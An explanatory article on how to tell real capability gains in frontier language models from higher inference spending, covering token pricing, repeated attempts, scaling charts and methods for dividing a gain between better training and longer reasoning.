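# Capability gains and rising costs in frontier language models: how to tell them apart

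## What the claim says and what it runs together

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, after learning from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers release new models every few months, and a new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of running the best available model on three well-known benchmarks has been rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year. Some observers conclude that much of the recent progress came from higher spending by developers and their customers. Others think that methods improve so quickly that the expense hardly matters.

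Two Anthropic models show the difficulty. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, ran Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, through its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Fable 5 scored 62 and Fable 5.1 scored 66, then the highest result the company had measured. Anthropic had kept its basic prices for input and output text the same and charged 75% less for text that the model had already processed once. But the average cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.76 because Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as much.

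The four extra points could come from a more able model, or from similar ability with more room to work. At a slightly more frugal setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 for $2.72 a task, which is three points more than Fable 5 for 13% less money. But Anthropic had also cut its prices, which saved about $1.40 a task at the top setting. If the cut saved the same proportion at the frugal setting, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $3.73 a task at the old rates, more than Fable 5. So longer answers account for some of the change and Anthropic's pricing for some more. A better model presumably explains the rest, but we can't tell from these figures how much that is.

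### The basic terms

Models read and write in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Developers charge one rate per million input tokens (what the user sends) and a higher rate per million output tokens (what the model writes).

"Compute" means the number of computing operations. A developer uses training compute once, to make a model. Much of it goes to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. Each use of the finished model then requires inference compute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord likens pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee gets to do a job.

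A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers usually bill these reasoning tokens as output, even when the user never sees them. Many such models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much working they do. Fable 5.1 has five settings, from "low" to "max", and Artificial Analysis counted 13.1 million output tokens over the whole index at the lowest and 143.7 million at the highest. The model's training was the same at both settings, but its score rose from 58 to 66, twice the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

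Fable 5.1 is a closed model, so customers use it through Anthropic or its partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or sell access to it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, the best closed model scored 12 points higher than the best open-weight one.

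Version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general questions, and 60% of it uses private test sets or withheld answers. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The same model, Fable 5.1 at max effort, scored 66, 53 and 49 within two months as the tests changed.

### The arithmetic of a bill

The cost of a task follows from an accounting identity:

cost per task = sum over token types of (number of tokens × price per token)

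Suppose a model reads 10,000 input tokens at $4 per million and writes 3,000 output tokens at $20 per million. The input costs 4 cents and the output costs 6 cents, so the task costs 10 cents. Its successor costs half as much per token, for both input and output, but uses ten times as many tokens. The 100,000 input tokens cost 20 cents and the 30,000 output tokens cost 30 cents, so the task now costs 50 cents even though the price per token has halved.

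The bill also depends on the mix of tokens. If only the output had grown tenfold, the new bill would have been 32 cents. Real bills include more charges than this example. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* adds up the cost of input, reasoning and answer tokens, plus two charges for the cache, where a developer stores text the model has already processed so that the model can reread it at a lower price. The cache charges are significant. Over the index, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens and wrote 275 million, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. In agentic tests, where a model works through a task in many steps, much of the reading is rereading of cached text.

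The price per token and the cost per task can move in opposite directions, but people often treat them as the same. When Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, the listed price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported this as a 20% cost reduction for businesses and developers. That is correct for a customer whose input and output token counts stay the same. On the Intelligence Index at max effort, however, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $4.47 for the older model's cheapest setting and a 2.9-fold spread between settings, which puts its most expensive setting at about $13 per task. Fable 5.2 therefore cost about twice as much per task, despite its lower token prices.

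The reverse also happens. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra's token price at two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that cost per task rose only about 60%, because Astra used fewer tokens. Astra also matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed in July, scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at half the token price and cost about a quarter less per task.

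| Newer model (older model) | Index score | Listed token price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Fable 5) | 62 to 66 | same, but cache reads down 75% | $3.14 to $3.76 |
| Opus 5 (Fable 5) | 62 to 63 | halved | $3.14 to $2.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47 to 53 | up 2.5 times | about $2 to $3.26 |
| Fable 5.2 (Fable 5.1) | 49 to 65 | down 20% | about $13 to $26.54 |

These results are all at max effort, and scores can be compared only within a row because the index changed during the year. A single pair is weak evidence about whether progress is getting more expensive, since someone could pick the last row to show that it is or Opus 5 to show the opposite.

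### Four claims in one

"Spending explains the gains" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim can mean that developers put more compute into training, which they did for years. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. This spending need not raise the cost of running a task. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raised scores in competition mathematics and software repair without directly making the models more expensive to run.

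The claim can also mean that models use more inference compute on each task, as Fable 5.1 does when a user raises the effort setting. In that case, the user pays for the extra compute on every task.

Another version of the claim is that the best models have become more expensive per token. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* makes this complaint about Fable 5, which launched at double the token price of Anthropic's previous top model and scored 5.7% higher. If the price rose because the model is larger, this version overlaps with the claim about training, since a larger model generally takes more compute both to train and to generate each token.

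The rival explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods, data or software that lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. One example is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. With enough such progress, scores would rise even if spending stayed flat.

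More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they are hard to separate even in principle. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart, which Ord reproduces, showing that scores on a hard mathematics benchmark rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Earlier models could also have written longer answers, but o1's training made the extra length improve the results. The training is a better method, but its benefit arrives only when someone pays for the longer answers, so an analyst who attributes the gain entirely to the method or entirely to the spending will be partly wrong.

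Developers can also use the output of inference to train new models. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI ran o1 many times to generate training data for its successor, o3. In that case, the developer pays for the reasoning once, and later users get some of the benefit without paying for it again.

### Price as evidence

The claim about more expensive models needs rewording before anyone can test it, because a price cannot make a model capable. For example, Artificial Analysis estimates that Fable 5.1 would have cost $5.16 per task instead of $3.76 without Anthropic's discount on cached text. The model would still have written the same tokens and scored 66.

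A price can be evidence of a model's size, the compute used per token, and the developer's profit margin, none of which customers can see. The doubled price of Fable 5 could equally reflect a larger model or a higher margin. Gundlach and colleagues try to avoid this ambiguity by using open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware because rival hosts can undercut one another. They treat the trend in those prices as the better guide to technical change, and attribute the faster fall in closed-model prices to competition.

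### Who argues what, and why forecasters care

Ord puts the most weight on spending. He argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the returns from ever larger pre-training runs had weakened by late 2024, and that developers were shifting to scaling inference compute instead. Hans Gundlach and his MIT colleagues reach a compatible view from price data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that is one of their three benchmarks, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher inference spending.

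Epoch AI's cost researchers study what it costs to reach a score that some model has already reached. According to Gundlach and colleagues, they found token prices falling by a factor of between ten and a thousand a year. The MIT group finds a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten. Both findings are compatible with rising costs at the frontier, since matching an earlier record can get cheaper while reaching the current one gets more expensive. Another reply to the spending argument is that a bigger bill is not a bad sign if the model is doing a bigger job, and that the fair comparison is with what a person would charge for the same work.

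By that comparison, the model is sometimes more expensive than a person. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that on one such task o3 wrote as much text as the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica. He thought a person would have done it for under $5.

The source of a gain matters to a forecaster because a developer pays to train a better model once and every later use benefits, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of each task for as long as anyone wants the higher score. In a deliberately stark example, Ord supposes that transformative AI needs a model two generations beyond GPT-4, and that each generation takes 100 times the compute of the last. If developers scaled inference instead, each use would cost 10,000 times as much. A system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and would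 have little effect on the labour market at first. This assumes that a tenfold increase in inference improves results as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, which is the favourable end of the range Ord cites elsewhere. At the other end, it is worth only a threefold increase in pre-training, and the gains from scaling inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

The supply of chips also imposes a limit. A developer that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it, possibly millions of them. If the model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach its best performance, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

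Budgets also limit how many years costs can keep multiplying. A bill that triples every year is 243 times as large after five years, and one that grows eighteenfold each year is nearly two million times as large. A forecaster who extends a line of rising scores is therefore also betting, perhaps without noticing, that spending will keep growing. If better methods produced most of the rise, though, scores can keep improving after spending levels off.

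Ord expects any capability that starts out expensive to get cheaper, and thinks how fast its price falls would then determine when it reaches society. Falling prices are therefore part of the spending argument too. If prices keep falling by a factor of five to ten a year, the MIT group's rate, work that costs $10,000 an hour would cost $1 an hour in four to six years.

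## How spending more tokens raises a score

The simplest way to use more tokens on a task is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, which a reasoning effort setting controls. A user can also ask the model the same question many times, then take the most common answer or use a checker, such as a set of software tests, to pick out a correct one. An agent runs a command, reads the output and tries again if something failed, so it can use tokens over hundreds of steps on a single task. A developer can also run many agents at once, either separately or passing results to one another. Researchers call all of these methods inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on the same task to raise performance.

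The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes serial spending, on one long run, from parallel spending, on several shorter ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a long run gives the agent time to explore and fix its mistakes, while parallel runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The better choice depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel runs helped most on stand-alone questions and least on jobs such as software repair, where each step changes the files that the next step works on. This is presumably because each new run has to start the job from the beginning.

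Inference scaling also lets a user spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one, as Ord points out, whereas training a larger model raises the cost of every task. Ord expects the extra spending to help most on tasks with objectively verifiable answers and on work that takes people a long time.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one says nothing about the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

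chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1), this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

A model that scores 10% with one attempt could score 99% with 44, even though it is no better at the task. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved close to none of its problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. These figures come from a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes in a note on capability metrics.

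The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right, but someone still has to identify it. An answer picked at random from the 44 would be right 10% of the time, the same as asking once. Software tests and proof checkers can pick out right answers with little computation, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or an essay. A check that accepts some wrong answers also limits how reliable the accepted answers can be. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 right programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so an accepted program is right 69% of the time. Making more attempts would not raise that percentage.

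Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among three answers might pick the right one, but a vote among a thousand will almost certainly pick the wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, though, choosing an answer by majority vote or by a second model's scores stopped improving results after several hundred samples.

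The formula's other weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Two models could each score 10% on a benchmark of 100 problems in different ways. If one has a 10% chance on every problem, it would solve about 65 of them with ten attempts at each. If the other always solves the same ten problems and never solves the rest, ten attempts would still leave it at ten. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, because attempts by a single model share the same training and often the same weaknesses. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore usually gives too high an answer.

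### Equal gains for multiplied costs

The same formula helps explain the most common pattern in inference scaling. A problem with a one-in-ten chance of success takes roughly ten attempts, and a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes roughly a thousand. If a benchmark has about as many problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts brings in one more group of problems. The score then follows a logarithm:

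score ≈ a + b × log10(tokens)

Here a is a starting level and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. Each equal gain in score therefore requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor.

Agents show a similar pattern, apparently because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any tested agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. It describes the two as roughly proportional, although its round figures rise more steeply: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Either way, each increase in the token budget lets agents complete some longer tasks.

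AISI and the security company Irregular also ran models on private cybersecurity tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If this trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens, and reaching 80% would take more than 31 billion. The gains must eventually shrink, since no score can exceed 100%.

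Charts of these results usually put tokens on a logarithmic axis, which makes it hard to see how many more tokens each gain takes. A model might score 20% with 1 million tokens and gain 15 points with each tenfold increase, reaching 65% at 1 billion. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the scores form a straight line that looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, the first three points would sit within a centimetre of the left edge, so the line would rise steeply there and then run nearly flat across the rest of the page.

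Ord named this format the log-x chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Its logarithmic axis measures cost, so a straight line overstates how fast things are improving. Ord contrasts this with the chart of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where a straight line understates the pace of improvement because the logarithmic axis measures the achievement.

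A straight line on such a chart doesn't show how the model got its results, either. Ord compared OpenAI's charts for o1 with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. Those results also looked close to straight between about 20% and 80%. Skilled reasoning on hard problems might also require exponential increases in compute, so the shape fits both explanations. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI had put no numbers on its compute axis, and the published data gave little evidence either way.

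To tell capability gains from rising costs, Ord wants developers to plot a new model beside its predecessor, a brute-force baseline and human performance, over overlapping ranges of cost. A steeper line or a higher ceiling would impress Ord more than the same line moved to the left, which only makes every score cost the same fraction less. Alpha-beta pruning, a classic technique in game-playing programs, is an example of an advance that makes the line steeper, because it halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to look ahead. This standard is demanding, since moving the line left by a factor of ten in the example above would give every user 15 extra points for the same number of tokens.

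### Plateaus and overthinking

Researchers disagree about how far the line continues. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Its chart groups results from many models into bands by tokens used, with a line through the average of the ten best models in each band. Those models can differ between bands, so the chart doesn't show how a single model's score would change if it used more tokens.

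*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr, reports that METR's researchers expected models such as o1-preview to plateau quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, as they took more samples. At one point the curve seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but with more data it never quite leveled off.

Longer reasoning within a single answer raises scores less reliably. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, some reasoning models write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for little benefit. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this waste, which only costs money, from harmful overthinking, in which the extra reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong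 one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked such reversals problem by problem and found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. But hard questions tend to get longer answers, so a comparison that pools easy and hard questions would show this even if long reasoning did no harm. The evidence from tracked reversals is more convincing because it compares successive answers to the same problem.

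A model can overthink at 8,000 tokens while an agent still improves at 10 million, probably because the agent gets new information from outside, such as by running the code or testing the exploit. A model that only reasons for longer has no outside results to correct its mistakes. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations where the models had no tools, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

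The way researchers draw scaling curves can also hide overthinking. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved from the moment the model submits a right answer, even if it later submits a wrong one, so their curves can't go down. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then moved away from them.

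### How much newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests. They took six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 and gave each the same harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its memory. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. The table shows the average gain on each benchmark over the score at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

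| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
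| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's budget rose by only about a third, so its small gain does not show that spending has little effect. All six models were still improving on it at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used 12 problems and the gain varied across models by almost as much as its average.

Extra tokens usually raised the newer models' scores more. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than those of their successors. To see what had changed, McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks, adding a set of cybersecurity challenges. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, counting only tasks that a model solved in at least two separate runs. They were also more reliable on five of the benchmarks, and on four they used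 fewer tokens for tasks they could already do. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently, rather than from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens.

A small token budget can hide progress. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that the length doubled every 4.7 months with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, new releases would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase.

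Newer models also improved at a fixed token budget, so larger budgets can't account for the whole trend. But the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An analyst who tested old models on small budgets and new ones on large budgets would be mixing the effect of better models with the effect of larger budgets. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

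### Unfair comparisons and expensive abilities

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model that is no better than the old one. Both would score 40% with 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million. If the developer runs the old version at its default effort, which uses 1 million tokens, and the new one at maximum effort, which uses 10 million, the announcement will show a gain of 15 points. If the announcement leaves out the token counts, readers can't tell that the gain came from the extra tokens.

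Using majority voting for only one of the models being compared has the same effect. On yes-or-no questions, a model with an independent 60% chance of being right each time would score about 85% if it answered 25 times and took the majority. Compared with an older model that also scores 60% but answers only once, it would appear to gain 25 points, at 25 times the cost.

The harness can matter as much as the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so that the model can continue past its limit on how much text it can handle at once. An older model without compaction might stop early and look less able than it is. Feedback also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their submissions were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. A user who doesn't already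 have the answer can't give that feedback.

Developers can also leave out failures. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, each costing less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems in total at that price, each solution would have cost $20,000. To account for failures, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

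Giving both models the same budget, harness and feedback removes an advantage that came from an unfair comparison, but not a real ability that costs more to use. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, appeared to reach the limit of its ability early on. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed most of the 32 steps on average, and AISI reports that it was the first model to finish the whole attack. Completing the attack therefore required both the newer model and a large budget. A large budget need not be prohibitively expensive. In AISI's work with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

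METR therefore treats a model's score as a curve over spending. A single number describes the model well enough if the curve is nearly flat, but means little without the budget if the curve is still rising. A newer model might reach the old scores for less money, or it might reach scores that its predecessor could hardly have achieved at any price. The second is hard to establish because researchers only test up to some limit. A model that levels off at 100 million tokens might improve again with a better harness or a thousand times the budget.

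### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has spent on that scale. In September 2026, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, since a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speeds in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* covers the subsequent dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

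OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures. About 10,000 agents worked in parallel and reached the solution 88 hours after the first ones started. They wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would be about a century. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. This estimate excludes input tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run.

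The spending was vast, but the model was also new. OpenAI calls it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and credits the effort partly to a "step change" in its performance. The account includes no comparable run by an earlier model, so readers can't tell from it how much of the achievement came from the budget.

The repeated-attempts formula shows why the result alone can't settle this. If each of 10,000 independent agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one would find it would be 63%. These agents weren't independent, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages, but a group this large can still succeed even if each member is very unlikely to. OpenAI also had a reliable way to check the proof, since a computer could verify it in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. GPT-6 Astra helped with that step, which took another 17 hours.

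OpenAI's staff also contributed by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem and using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. Earlier in the effort, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, it also switched to a version of the model with more training, so even this one run doesn't measure a single model's ability.

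A fair test would give GPT-6 Astra the same harness, starting prompts, number of agents and 130 billion output tokens, with a copy of the internet from before the proof came out, so that it would have to find the Euler solution itself, as the new model did. A second run could match the dollars spent instead of the tokens, if OpenAI disclosed what its internal model costs. If Astra succeeded, that would show that the solution had required the larger budget and not the new model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even if Astra would succeed in a third of such attempts, it would still fail twice in a row 44% of the time.

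Few people will pay $6.5 million several times to find out, but OpenAI could run cheaper tests. It could try both models on the Euler problem, which took less than 1% as many agent-hours, and on other open problems of similar difficulty, then plot how often each model succeeds at several budgets. According to METR, OpenAI has already published such a curve for another mathematical question, the Erdős unit-distance problem.

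There is some indirect evidence about older models. By Willison's account, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge worked on these problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and made a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI acknowledges that they were the first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Older models were therefore useful for closely related work. But two expert mathematicians directed them, so this doesn't show what the same models would have done with 10,000 agents and much less guidance.

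Anyone who runs the test now must also avoid using the proof's result. OpenAI didn't know whether smooth flows could break down, so it assigned some agents to prove that they can't and others to prove that they can. Assigning every agent to prove the correct answer from the start would give the older model a hint that the new one didn't have.

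## Dividing a gain between a better model and longer reasoning

A new model often comes with a larger token budget, so its gain over the old model has two sources. To separate them, an analyst needs to test both models at both budgets. Let f(c) be a model's score when it can use c tokens per task. The total gain is

gain = f_new(c_new) − f_old(c_old)

Suppose the tests give these scores:

| | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
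|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

The new model with the large budget scores 35 points more than the old model with the small one. An analyst could switch to the new model at the small budget, which adds 5 points, and then raise the budget, which adds 30:

[f_new(c_old) − f_old(c_old)] + [f_new(c_new) − f_new(c_old)] = 5 + 30

Call this the training-first split. In a budget-first split, the analyst gives the old model the large budget, which adds 15 points, and then switches to the new model, which adds 20:

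[f_old(c_new) − f_old(c_old)] + [f_new(c_new) − f_old(c_new)] = 15 + 20

Longer reasoning accounts for 86% of the gain in the training-first split and 43% in the budget-first split, although the scores are the same.

The two splits differ because each change increases the gain from the other. The new model alone adds 5 points and the larger budget alone adds 15, but together they add 35. The remaining 15 points, which statisticians call the interaction, appear only when both changes are made. They count as longer reasoning in the training-first split and as training in the budget-first split.

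The interaction is largest when the old model gains nothing from more tokens. If the old model scored 40% at both budgets, the budget-first split would attribute all 35 points to training. The training-first split would still attribute 5 points to training and 30 to the larger budget.

Both splits are valid, but they answer different questions. The training-first figure, 30 points, is what a customer with the new model would lose by going back to the small budget. The budget-first figure, 15 points, is what the same customer could have gained by using a larger budget with the old model. An analyst can also average the two, which game theorists call the Shapley value. That gives 22.5 points to longer reasoning, but only because the rule divides the interaction equally.

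The interaction can also be negative, if extra tokens help the old model more than the new one. McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this when they let models submit several answers to the same task. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from the extra submissions, apparently because they solved more tasks on the first one. This pattern is weak because it is based on only six models. But on FrontierMath, the newer models kept improving at budgets where the oldest had levelled off, so the sign of the interaction may depend on the task and on how a model uses its extra tokens.

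### Estimates from one pair of Claude models

Two well-known attempts to measure the split use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It suits the purpose because users can turn its long reasoning, called extended thinking, on or off. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added.

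Ho and Berg measured progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pre-training compute to get the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the known scores and training compute of a family of models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the non-reasoning model they were comparing it with. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Gains for the Claude models were around tenfold, though individual estimates ranged from one to 100.

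About half of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking came from the change of model, measured with thinking turned off. Turning thinking on contributed the other half. These factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is roughly threefold from each source.

Ho and Berg pointed out that even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed half of the gain to training, but some of that half therefore came from longer answers.

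Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) used the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a straight line through them. The older model's score fell slightly below the line. Ord took the vertical distance from that score to the line as the effect of training, since it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain, along the line to the highest score, came from longer reasoning.

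| Benchmark | Total gain in points | At the old token count | From longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model on MATH level 5 and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond.

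This is the training-first split, so the whole interaction counts as longer reasoning. A budget-first split would require 3.5 Sonnet's score with 30 times the tokens, which neither analysis tested. If the extra tokens wouldn't have raised its score, training would account for all 34 points on MATH level 5 instead of six. 3.5 Sonnet could probably have benefited from some of them, for example by answering 30 times and taking a vote.

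Ord says that RL taught the model to use much longer reasoning productively, so the percentages don't show that a customer could have bought 82% of the improvement without the new model. They support his point about running costs, which is that someone has to pay for the longer reasoning on every task.

### How much the percentages depend on assumptions

The share of the gain that comes from longer reasoning depends on the token budget. On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. If the comparison had stopped at ten times the old token count, the total gain would have been about 25 points, and longer reasoning would have accounted for 76% of it. At three times the old count, the share would have been 60%. The 82% figure therefore applies to 3.7 Sonnet at its most expensive setting, and the share is smaller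 at lower settings.

Ord also assumes that the line stays straight below the lowest measured score. He had to extend it that far because 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off, so nobody measured it at 3.5 Sonnet's token count. Doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points, so if 3.7 Sonnet without thinking is on the line, it scored about 12 points more than 3.5 Sonnet. Ord's method attributes half of those points to the extra tokens. If the true curve is flat below the lowest measured score, all 12 come from training, and the share of the gain from longer reasoning falls from 82% to about 65%.

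The older model scored close to zero on OTIS Mock AIME. A straight line is least realistic near zero because no score can go below it, and Ord acknowledges that this partly explains the extreme 92% figure. An S-shaped curve would probably fit better, but Ord reports that with any such curve, training still has a substantially smaller effect than longer reasoning.

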